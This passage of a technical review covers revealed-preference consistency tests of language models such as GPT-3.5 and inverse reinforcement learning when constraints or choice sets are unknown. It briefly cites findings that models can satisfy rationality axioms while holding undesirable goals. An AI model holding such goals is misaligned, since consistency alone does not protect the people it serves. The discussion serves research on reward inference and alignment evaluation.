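The model answered 25 questions on each of four topics: risky assets, payments today or in a month, payments to itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. For each set of 25, Chen and colleagues calculated the critical cost efficiency index, a score based on Afriat's theorem. The index is 1 if some utility function explains all the choices, and otherwise measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. It is 0.5 for the person in the earlier example who did five hours of B on Monday and five of A on Tuesday, with five hours to spare each time.

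The model averaged at least 0.997 on every subject, and the human participants averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Random answers almost always contained contradictions, so the test wasn't trivial. The researchers then fitted utility functions to the choices.

| Subject (a is the weight on ...) | People: a | People: ρ | GPT-3.5: a | GPT-3.5: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (the better outcome) | 0.618 | 0.335 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
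| Time (today) | 0.513 | 0.981 | 0.504 | 0.466 |
| Giving (oneself) | 0.735 | 0.330 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| Food (meat) | 0.583 | 0.386 | 0.501 | 0.491 |

The human values differ from subject to subject, and the near-linear utility for time resembles the San Diego results. The model's values are all close to a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, both for choices about a stranger's income and for choices about tomatoes.

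Dividing points in proportion to their returns would produce exactly these values. For example, if a point buys 80 cents of one thing or 20 cents of the other, 80 points go to the first and 20 to the second. Anyone who always follows this rule behaves like a utility maximiser with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, and gets a perfect score. When a question on giving offered these returns, one of the model's printed answers was 80 points for itself and 20 for the other person. However, a printed answer in the time task split the points 75 and 25 for the same returns. The study didn't investigate the mechanism either, so the rule is only a possible explanation.

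Changing how the questions were asked had a large effect. The original questions stated how much one point would buy. When they instead stated how many points one unit would cost, with the same budgets, the average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. Replacing the free division with a list of 11 options lowered the averages to between 0.780 and 0.908 and produced many more corner choices. People's scores also fell in some cases, but by less.

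### Consistent choices and stable values

A high score shows that one set of answers fits some utility function. If the values are stable, roughly the same function should still fit when the wording, the order of the options or the occasion changes.

Suppose a program always puts the whole budget on whichever activity the question names first. If A comes first in 25 questions, the program always chooses ten hours' worth of A and scores 1, and we would infer a very large θ. If B comes first in the next 25, it scores 1 again, and we would infer a θ near zero. Both sets of choices are perfectly consistent, but they imply opposite preferences. Chen and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by checking that the model bought less of an item as its price rose. They had to replace zeros here too, but they used a rank correlation, which depends much less on the replacement value than a regression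 slope does.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such scores to evaluate language models and to train them by penalising inconsistency. Neither use requires anyone to supply correct answers, because the axioms apply only to the model's choices. Andrews recommends giving the model one role per batch of questions, since a forecaster and a retirement saver needn't agree. A fixed role makes the test fairer, but passing it doesn't show that the model is consistent in other roles. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning specialised roles such as "economist" made a model's choices considerably less consistent.

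Andrews says consistency isn't enough, because a model can satisfy every axiom with beliefs and goals that "could be terrible". A study by Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly met the axioms of expected utility but sometimes showed unappealing goals. Training on the penalty alone also has a weakness, because the program that always picks the first item already has a penalty of zero within each batch.

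People often fail these tests, although they presumably have preferences. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) examined 154 people who each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Only 20 were fully consistent, and the average score was 0.870. Consistency was still a useful approximation for predicting choices. The researchers further trained Chronos-2, a model that forecasts numerical series, on the choices of 40,000 perfectly consistent simulated consumers. This reduced its error in predicting the real people's next choice by 31 per cent, and its error over longer horizons by 17 to 18 per cent.

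Those simulated consumers drew their spending shares at random from all possible divisions, so they almost never chose a corner. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extra training helps the model predict choices at the limit. The model also only forecast other people's decisions and made none of its own.

### Ideal points inside the feasible set

All these designs assume that people always want more and so use the whole budget. But many preferences have an ideal point. Someone might want four hours of A, three of B, and the rest of the day free. A survey respondent may rate their agreement with a policy as 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and not wish it were higher.

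*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) finds ideal points by giving each survey answer a price. The respondent moves linked sliders, so raising one answer forces a change in another. Seror measures amounts from every corner of the answer space, not only from zero as in an ordinary budget, so that the budget lines slope in different directions.

Suppose a respondent's ideal answers to two questions are 6 and 7, and that they choose the closest point to this ideal on every line. The researcher sees only the choices. On the line where the answers add up to 9, the respondent picks (4, 5). If utility never falls as both answers move towards the ideal, the ideal answers must both be at or above the chosen ones, or both at or below them. Otherwise the respondent could have moved along the line and brought both answers closer to the ideal.

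On the next line, anchored at the corner (10, 0), the first answer must exceed the second by 3. The respondent picks (8, 5). This time the ideal must lie up and to the left of the choice, or down and to the right. Apart from a few points along the edges, the two choices together narrow the ideal to a first answer between 4 and 8 and a second answer of at least 5.

The choices on lines from the two remaining corners might be (7, 8) and (5, 8). The ideal must then be between 5 and 7 on the first question and between 5 and 8 on the second, again ignoring the edges. Four choices have narrowed the ideal to 6 per cent of the answer space without any assumed formula for utility. Lines from the first corner alone would always have left two possibilities, one on each side of the choice.

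Seror tried the method on 469 French respondents, who answered two questions about policy priorities freely and then under 19 different constraints. Thirty-five per cent of the constrained answers were at the end of a scale, but they remain usable because the argument about moving along the line also holds at the ends. For the median respondent, the possible ideal points covered less than 1 per cent of the answer space.

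That precision comes from the choices that a single ideal point can explain. On average, these were at most 82 per cent of a respondent's choices, and the method sets the rest aside. The respondent's free answer helps to position the budget lines but is not used in the inequalities, so researchers can compare what people say they want with what their trade-offs imply.

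## Demonstrations over time: inverse reinforcement learning under constraints

In a budget experiment, one choice has no effect on the next, but elsewhere it often does. A long day of A, for example, may leave a person too tired to do much the day after. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour over time, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. IRL researchers call the person demonstrating the behaviour the expert. Most of the methods below assume the expert's constraints are known.

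### Constrained Markov decision processes

Suppose a person wakes up either rested or tired and chooses to spend the day on A or on B. A is more likely than B to leave them tired. A Markov decision process describes this problem with a list of states (rested, tired), a list of actions (A, B) and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

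A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit b on the average cost. The person's problem is then to

maximise (1−γ) E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to (1−γ) E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

where E stands for the expected value and t counts the days. If a day of A costs 1 and a day of B costs nothing, b = 0.5 means that the person can spend at most half their days on A, with earlier days counting for more. Unlike the ten-hour limit, this constraint applies to average behaviour and never rules out A on a particular day.

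Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe behaviour by its occupancy measure,

μ(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time the person spends taking action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, someone who does A on the first day and B on every later day has a share of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The expected reward is then just the sum of r(s, a) μ(s, a), and the expected cost is a similar sum. The shares can't be negative, and the time spent in each state has to match the rate at which the person arrives there. All these conditions are linear, so the feasible set has flat sides and corners, and normal cones work as they did for the triangle of hours.

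### Allowing for imperfect experts

Most IRL methods allow for some randomness in the expert's behaviour. Entropy-regularised IRL assumes that the expert maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy of their policy. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) in each state, is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(q(s, a′)/β)

where the sum runs over all actions a′, and q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. A larger β makes the expert's choices more random.

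This is a form of Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its utility. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different version, which calculates the value of each action as if the expert would act optimally from the next step onwards. The entropy-regularised version instead accounts for the randomness in the expert's later choices. The two versions are the same when there is only one choice to make.

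### Boltzmann-rational choice at the ten-hour limit

When the options form a continuous range, a Boltzmann-rational model gives a density over that range and no extra probability at its ends. Take a single choice of A between zero and ten hours, with utility θA. The density of A is θe^(θA)/(e^(10θ) − 1), which at the limit equals

θ/(1 − e^(−10θ))

This is 0.16 per hour when θ is 0.1, and almost exactly θ when θ is 1 or more. Because this is a truncated density, the probability of exactly ten hours is zero however large θ is.

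Weeks of exactly ten hours therefore raise the estimate of θ far too much. A corner probability levels off as preferences grow stronger because it can't exceed 1, but this density rises without bound. Suppose the diary shows ten hours in each of ten weeks, and the prior for ln θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For large θ the likelihood is proportional to θ¹⁰, so the most probable value of ln θ is 10, which makes θ about 22,000. Each further week at the limit multiplies that estimate by 2.7. With the same prior and number of choices, the mixed likelihood gave an estimate of 24. The two utility functions differ, so the estimates aren't directly comparable, but the earlier one grew much more slowly, reaching only 197 after 100 choices at the limit.

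A finite list of options avoids the zero probability but makes the answer depend on the list. With θ = 1, the probability of ten hours is 63 per cent if the options are whole hours, 39 per cent if they are half-hours and 1.7 per cent if they are minutes. If the diary rounds to the nearest half-hour, it is better to keep the continuous density and calculate the probability of anything above 9.75 hours, which can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on an arbitrary list. The model still treats every shortfall from ten hours as an error, though, and gives zero probability to choosing exactly ten.

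### Approximations that assume a zero gradient

Over many time steps, the sum or integral in the denominator covers every possible course of action and soon becomes too large to compute. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid this by looking only at the reward near the demonstration. They approximate the total reward by a quadratic function around the demonstrated actions and integrate over all actions, with no limits. For a single action, the log-likelihood becomes

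½ g²/H + ½ ln(−H) − ½ ln 2π

where g is the gradient of the reward at the demonstrated action and H is its second derivative, which is negative at a peak. Rewards score well if they have a small gradient and a sharp peak at the demonstration.

An advantage of this approach is that the demonstration need only be better than nearby alternatives. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. In their navigation test, their method found the right policy from such demonstrations, but earlier methods did not, no matter how many they were given.

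At a limit, however, the gradient can be large. With ten hours of A and the logarithmic utility from the running example, g is θ/11 − 1, which is positive for every θ above 11. The approximate likelihood is highest at a θ of about 11.5. If the person's true θ is 50, the approximation makes 50 about 75 times less likely than 11.5 after one observation, and more weeks at the limit strengthen the wrong conclusion. The exact Boltzmann density keeps rising with θ, so it has the opposite fault of favoring ever larger values. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions imply only that θ is at least 11.

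The linear utility θA has no curvature, so the approximation is undefined. Levine and Koltun's algorithm temporarily adds curvature in such cases. But for any fixed amount of added curvature, the likelihood of ten hours is highest at θ = 0, which would mean that a person who takes as much of A as they can doesn't care about it.

The inverse KKT approach solves this problem by including the multipliers. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) describes how to solve the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a whole demonstration to find the reward weights and the multipliers together. There are often too many unknowns, so the analyst sets the multiplier to zero wherever a constraint is inactive, meaning that it does not hold with equality, as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explains. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human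 Manipulation Task* (2018) uses the same conditions to learn both a person's objective and some of the constraints.

Suppose someone with θ = 15 has ten hours on Monday and twenty on Tuesday. They spend all ten hours on A on Monday and 19.6 hours on A on Tuesday. Tuesday's choice is interior and gives θ = 15. With that value, Monday's choice gives a multiplier of 15/11 − 1, or 0.36, on the requirement that B not be negative. An analyst who assumed a zero gradient on both days would get 11 from Monday and 15 from Tuesday, and would have to choose a value in between. If every day were like Monday, the multipliers could account for any θ above 11, and the method would again give only that lower bound.

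### All the rewards that fit an expert

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this result for constrained Markov decision processes. They write the expert's objective as the expected reward minus a convex function f(μ), called the regulariser, which for the entropy model is −β times the average entropy. If some behaviour satisfies all the inequality constraints with room to spare, an expert with occupancy measure μ is optimal for a reward r exactly when

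r ∈ ∂f(μ) + N(μ)

Here ∂f(μ) is the set of subgradients of f, which is just its gradient wherever f is smooth, and N(μ) is the normal cone of the feasible set at μ. With entropy and more than one state, the gradient is β ln π(a|s), so the expert's action frequencies give one reward that fits. The normal cone contains all the changes to that reward that would leave the behaviour optimal:

- **Potential shaping.** Choose any number η(s) for each state. Add η(s) to the reward for every action in that state, and subtract γ times the expected η of the next state. Over time these terms cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the person starts.
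- **Active cost constraints.** Add any non-negative multiple of the cost to the reward. The expert would like to incur more of the cost but can't.
- **Actions the expert never takes.** Lower their reward by any amount.

The formula explains their two-action example, in which the rewards are 0 and 2 and a rule caps the probability of the second action at 3/4. With one state and β = 1, the gradient of f is ln μ + 1 for each action, or about (−0.39, 0.71). The gap between these numbers is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is what an observer who ignored the cap would infer. Potential shaping adds the same constant to both rewards here, so it leaves the gap unchanged. But because the cap is active, we can also add any non-negative amount to the second reward, so 1.10 is the smallest gap that fits. The true gap of 2 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.90.

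Without a cap, entropy regularisation would determine the gap exactly, because it rules out corners. The gradient of f grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, so the expert takes every action at least occasionally. This follows from the assumed form of randomness, just as never choosing zero hours of A follows from assuming a utility of θ ln A. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what happens with a different regulariser, half the sum of the squared probabilities. With rewards of 0 and 2 and no cap, the expert always chooses the second action, and an observer can conclude only that the gap is at least 1. Even without cost constraints, what we can learn about the reward depends on how we model the expert's randomness.

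### Rewriting a constraint as a penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an observer can treat constraints as part of the reward for the environment in which the expert acted. If the regulariser is strictly convex, as entropy is, the expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is r minus the cost times its multiplier. In the two-action example, an expert with no cap and a second reward of 1.10 instead of 2 chooses the second action 75 per cent of the time.

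However, the right penalty depends on the limit. The table shows how often the expert would choose the second action under other caps, and what an observer would predict from the penalised reward if they also enforced the new cap.

| Cap on the second action | Expert's choice | Prediction from the penalised reward | Penalty that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 75% (observed) | 75% | 75% | 0.90 |
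| 80% | 80% | 75% | 0.61 |
| none | 88% | 75% | 0 |

The penalised reward predicts correctly when the cap is tighter and incorrectly when it is looser. It also combines the expert's preference with the effect of a rule, so an observer can't recover the preference from the number 1.10 alone.

The equivalence fails without regularisation. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 and the expert makes no random errors. The best policy under the 75 per cent cap is to choose the second action exactly 75 per cent of the time. The multiplier is 1, so both penalised rewards are 0, and every policy is optimal under them, including those that break the cap.

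### When a reward transfers to a new environment

Much of the appeal of IRL is that a reward, unlike a copied policy, might help us predict what the expert would do elsewhere. Potential shaping makes this difficult even without constraints. Suppose a room has two doors, the left one leading to a library and the right one to a kitchen. A shaped reward might subtract 0.9 for using the left door and add 1 on the next step for being in the library. With γ = 0.9 these terms cancel, so we can't detect them from the expert's behaviour. If someone then swaps the two rooms, the left door still has the penalty, but the bonus now comes after using the right door. The shaped reward therefore favours the right door by an extra 1.8 for reasons unrelated to the expert's preferences.

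Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general when the regulariser, like entropy, keeps every action in use. A recovered reward is guaranteed to give the right behaviour under all slightly different transition laws and all constraint limits if and only if it matches the expert's reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from a single environment never determine the reward this precisely if the observer allows any reward function and there is more than one state.

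Demonstrations can identify the reward exactly if the observer already knows that it is a weighted sum of certain features, such as one for each place where a reward might be. They do so if no such sum, other than zero, can also be produced by combining potential shaping with the costs. An observer who knows the transition law and the costs can check this condition by calculating the ranks of three matrices. Passing the check doesn't show that the features are right, since an observer who wrongly assumes that some places have no reward could still pass.

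They tested these conditions in a simulated grid of 36 cells. The expert can move up, down, left or right, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells give a reward of 0.5. Separate constraints limit the expert's discounted share of time in each of two rectangular areas to 2 per cent. One version of IRL allowed rewards only in the 20 cells along the edge of the grid, which satisfies the rank condition. The other allowed a reward in every cell, which doesn't. Both learned from the expert's exact occupancy measure, so neither was affected by sampling error.

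The table gives the loss, measured by the expert's true objective, from following the best policy for each recovered reward.

| Method | Allowed rewards | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints included | edge cells | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Constraints included | all cells | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored | edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
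| Constraints ignored | all cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The last two rows show the danger of hidden penalties. The method that ignored the constraints could reproduce their effect fairly well when it was allowed a reward in every cell, because it could place penalties in the restricted areas. Its loss was a tenth of the less flexible version's while the limits were in place, but twice the less flexible version's once they were removed. A good fit to the demonstrations was therefore not evidence that the reward would transfer.

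In a second test the methods had only samples, from 10 to 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 steps each. The policies from constrained IRL approached the expert's as the data grew, while those from unconstrained IRL remained far from it. The error in the inferred rewards depended more on how the researchers bounded the weights. Limiting the sum of their absolute values worked much better than limiting the sum of their squares, with or without constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour think this is because the first limit favours rewards that are zero in most places, as the true reward was.

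They also prove how many demonstrations are enough to learn a good policy in the original environment. With 36 features of size at most 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, about 23,000 sufficiently long demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many. The guarantee applies to the expert's behaviour under the same limits, so it holds even when many different rewards fit the demonstrations.

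### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations in more than one environment can rule out rewards that a single environment can't. In the room with two doors, we could watch the expert before and after the swap. If the charge and payment were part of the reward, they would affect the expert's choices after the swap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof uses the same idea. They construct two transition laws, each arbitrarily close to the original, that share only constant shaping terms.

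Two almost identical environments help little with real data. If the swap happened on only one day in a hundred, it would change each door's value only slightly, and many demonstrations would be needed to distinguish that change from chance. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same two researchers, measures the difference between environments by the principal angles between their sets of shaping terms. The first angle is always zero because every environment allows constants. The second controls the error, and the larger it is, the better the recovered reward transfers.

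Changing a limit can also help, but only if the change loosens it. In the two-action example, a cap of 75 per cent showed that the gap was at least 1.10. A cap of 80 per cent would raise this bound to ln 4, or 1.39. With a cap of 90 per cent, the expert would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, so the cap would no longer bind and the observer could infer that the gap is 2. Tightening the cap to 50 per cent would show only that the gap isn't negative, which the observer already knew.

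### Choosing which environment to observe

Demonstrations take up people's time, so it matters which ones the observer asks for. Bajgar and colleagues work within a single environment and choose starting states for demonstrations that are likely to reveal where an apprentice, a program that acts on the inferred reward, would make serious mistakes. An earlier method asked for demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. In one test environment, an agent that enters a "jail" state can never leave, so all actions there are equally good and the expert chooses among them at random. The earlier method kept requesting demonstrations from that state, although they provided no useful information.

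No choice of starting state can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. To remove it, the observer has to change the environment itself. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose from a fixed list of transition laws, or dynamics. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's friction or weight much more cheaply than it can obtain another skilled demonstration.

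Their method has two phases:

1. Go through the available environments in turn, collecting demonstrations in each, until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the search.
2. For each environment, estimate how strongly the expert's policy there would respond to small changes in the reward. Choose the one that would respond most to the changes about which the data so far say least, collect demonstrations there, update the estimate and repeat.

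The guarantee limits the worst loss, in any environment on the list, from replacing the expert's policy with one based on the recovered reward. After a long enough first phase, this loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. It grows with the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal, but not with the number of environments. If 100 environments can reveal only five such aspects, going through them all in turn gives a bound about 20 times larger than this one. An environment outside the list adds a further error that no amount of data can remove if behaviour there depends on an aspect that no listed environment reveals.

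The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert is. If the second assumption is wrong, the results still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. The required length of the first phase depends on the unknown reward, so in the experiments Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for that phase.

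They first simulated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. For more varied sets, the table gives the worst loss (multiplied by 100) across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the uniform sets, every pair differed strongly, while in the mixed sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

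| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the uniform sets, most of the improvement came from the variety of environments, and taking them in turn did nearly as well as actively choosing them. Active choice mattered more in the mixed sets because many of the environments were redundant.

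The version without a first phase did best in both columns, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. It also did best in a second experiment with 100 small mazes, where it reduced the worst loss as much with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The method often chose mazes with unreachable goals. In an open maze with blocked goals, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another. Making the best options infeasible thus revealed how the expert valued the rest. This inference depends on the entropy model, in which equal probabilities mean equal values. Under this model, a real person who always turned left out of habit would appear to prefer the cells on the left.

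Villin and colleagues varied the dynamics but did not address constraint limits. Their measure of information would need to be changed for a cap like the one in the two-action example. While the cap binds, a small change in the reward does not change the expert's policy, so the measure would assign no value to a demonstration, even though the demonstration shows that the gap is at least 1.10. To find the exact gap, the observer has to loosen the cap until the expert stops short of it, which may be unacceptable if the cap is there for safety.

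## When the observer does not know the feasible set

In the earlier example of a place that closes after four hours, an observer who didn't know the closing time mistook a lower bound on θ, 5/7, for its exact value. If the observer instead thinks four hours is the shortest visit allowed, they would conclude that θ is at most 5/7 rather than at least 5/7, because the person seems to be doing as little of A as they can.

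| Hours of A the observer thinks were possible | Conclusion from a choice of four hours |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (correct) | θ is at least 5/7 |
| 0 to 10 | θ is exactly 5/7 |
| 4 to 10 | θ is at most 5/7 |

For a person with θ = 3, only the first conclusion is true. More days of data don't expose the mistake, because the person leaves after four hours every day, so the record looks consistent.

Assuming a limit that does not exist also causes problems. If there is no closing time and θ is 5/7, an observer who assumes one concludes that θ is at least 5/7, which is true but less informative. The problem is worse in a mixed likelihood, where each four-hour day contributes the probability m/(m + 5/7). This probability keeps rising with m, so a diary made up of such days gives no finite estimate of m.

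### Five kinds of mistake about the choice set

An option can also be missing because the person never noticed it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they saw. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

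The robot in this study models people as Boltzmann-rational, so the denominator of each choice probability is a sum over all the options in the choice set. If the robot sums over the wrong options, it infers different rewards from the same choice.

Freedman and colleagues classify the possible mistakes by two features, shown as a letter and a number in the table below. The letter is A if both sets contain the best option in the two sets combined, judged by the person's true reward, and B if only the robot's set does. The number describes how the robot's set relates to the person's. There is no class B1, because a robot's set that lies inside the person's can't contain an option the person lacks. The classification also leaves out cases where the person chooses something outside the robot's set, since the robot can then detect its mistake and fall back on a safe default.

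| Class | Who has the best option | Robot's set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both | inside the person's | 0.04 |
| A2 | both | contains the person's | −0.04 |
| A3 | both | overlaps with the person's | −0.001 |
| B2 | robot's set only | contains the person's | 0.228 |
| B3 | robot's set only | overlaps with the person's | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated human starts in one corner and has up to 35 moves. Reaching the opposite corner earns a reward of 2, some squares contain lava, and each move adds or subtracts a constant amount. The robot doesn't know the reward weights on lava and on each move. For every class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each gridworld, 24 in all. The human demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the robot updated its beliefs twice, once assuming the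 correct set and once assuming the wrong one. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the beliefs from the wrong set instead of those from the correct set. It can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes leads to better behaviour by luck.

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The average in B3 was about as large as the value of reaching the goal, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the total. The researchers also measured entropy, the spread of the robot's beliefs. Mistakes in A1 and A3 tended to make the robot overconfident, and those in A2 and B2 underconfident. This pattern may not hold elsewhere. In the ten-hour example, adding options the person never had turns a lower bound on θ into an exact value, so the observer becomes more confident.

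B3 is the worst class because it is the only one in which the human's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the human had two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained this route and several that were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the human wanted both a long route and a lot of lava. In the ten-hour example, the observer who thinks that A takes at least four hours makes a B3 mistake, because four hours is the worst of the choices between four and ten hours for someone with θ = 3.

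The researchers added one case with a realistic bias, because people do not overlook options at random. In a fifth gridworld, the human took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that ended there. The robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The human's best remaining option was long and crossed lava, which misled the robot about both weights. This mistake about a single route led to a regret of 0.666.

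### When the errors cancel

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first, then the expected regret is zero.

A person with θ = 0.5 wants three hours of A, and chooses three hours whether the place closes after three hours or stays open for ten. If it closes after three but the observer thinks it stays open for ten, the observer concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is correct but more precise than the evidence justifies. If it stays open for ten but the observer thinks it closes after three, the observer concludes only that θ is at least 0.5, and loses information.

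The theorem doesn't cover an observer who misses a binding constraint, because it assumes that the choice is the same from both sets, and a binding constraint by definition changes the choice. The person with θ = 3 would choose four hours from one set and eight from the other, and errors about that person need not cancel.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The measured benefit in A2 is slight (mean 0.04, standard deviation 0.49), so the reason to follow this advice is to avoid B3. In the four-hour example, assuming even a very large set leads to the wrong θ, though it doesn't reverse the conclusion.

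The simulated humans also limit what we can learn from the experiment. They always picked the best option in their set, and, except in the goal-bias case, their sets were random samples of routes that would be optimal for some reward. Real people may overlook options for reasons related to what they want, and they make mistakes when choosing among the options they see. The researchers acknowledge that random sets are unrealistic and that the environments are simple.

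### Choice sets that nobody recorded

Economists face the same problem when they study hospital patients whose doctors offered them only some hospitals, or shoppers who know only some of the computers on sale. Economists usually assume that everyone considered every option. Some instead model how people come to consider an option, often assuming that this process is unrelated to their preferences. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that each person considered at least a certain number of options.

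Suppose the person has to pick one of five timetables, with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours of A, and picks four hours. If they considered at least three timetables, they missed at most two, so at most two of the others can be better for them than four hours. If θ were above 2.47, they would prefer six, eight and ten hours to four, which is one too many. The conclusion weakens as the assumed minimum falls:

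| Fewest timetables the person may have considered | What follows for θ |
|---|---|
| 5 | between 0.49 and 1 |
| 4 | at most 1.44 |
| 3 | at most 2.47 |
| 2 | nothing |

With data on many people, the same reasoning gives inequalities about shares. If everyone considers at least three of five options, each person's choice must be among their own best three. So the share of people who choose from any group of options can't exceed the share who have at least one of their best three in that group. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these inequalities use all the information in the data. The inequalities give a set of possible parameters, as with the partial identification methods discussed earlier. The method allows any relationship between what people want and what they consider. For example, cautious people may never look at the riskier options.

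They applied the method to 111,890 American households that bought collision insurance for a car. Each household chose one of five deductibles, the amount it would itself pay after an accident: $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. They assumed that each household maximises expected utility, has an aversion to risk that doesn't depend on its wealth, and considered at least three of the deductibles.

The estimates imply that a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss of $100 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Two models that specify exactly how choice sets form give much narrower ranges, of $115 to $117 and $211 to $216, but they contradict each other, and the data reject the first. An earlier study of Israeli drivers by Cohen and Einav, which assumed full choice sets, put the figure at $267. The low end of the wider range matters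 because economists have long found estimates of risk aversion implausibly high. The data are even compatible with a quarter of households being almost indifferent to risk.

If we also assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, at least 76 per cent of households must have considered fewer than five. Much of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. Moving from $100 to $200 saves a household the same amount on its premium as moving from $200 to $250. If each move saves $6, a household indifferent to risk should prefer $200 to $100 only when its chance of a claim is below 6 per cent, and $200 to $250 only when that chance is above 12 per cent. No household can meet both conditions, so none should choose $200, and risk aversion hardly changes this. Yet 15.2 per cent of households chose $200, slightly more than chose $100 and $250 together.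 Ordinary random errors can't easily explain this, because in standard models of such errors a worse option is not more popular than the better ones combined.

The 76 per cent figure still depends on the model of preferences. A household that looked at all five options but misread the price list could also end up with a $200 deductible. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of half the average price step, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

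### Inferring the constraint when the reward is known

In the reverse problem, constraint inference, the observer is assumed to know what the person wants and infers which limits would explain why they didn't get more of it. Scobee and Sastry proposed a maximum-likelihood method for this in 2019. Suppose we know that θ = 3 and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, choosing among whole hours of A. The probability of A hours is then proportional to (1+A)³(11−A). With no limit, the probability of four hours is 7 per cent. If more than four hours is impossible, it rises to 51 per cent because fewer options share the total probability. If the person chooses four hours on each of five days, that record is about 19,000 times more probable with the limit than without it.

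A rule that allowed only four hours would raise the probability to 100 per cent, so the rule that fits best may not be the true one. Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour well. Even in this example, there are 1,024 possible combinations of constraints on the other ten options. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that searching all such combinations is intractable in general. A greedy search instead adds, at each step, the constraint that raises the likelihood most.

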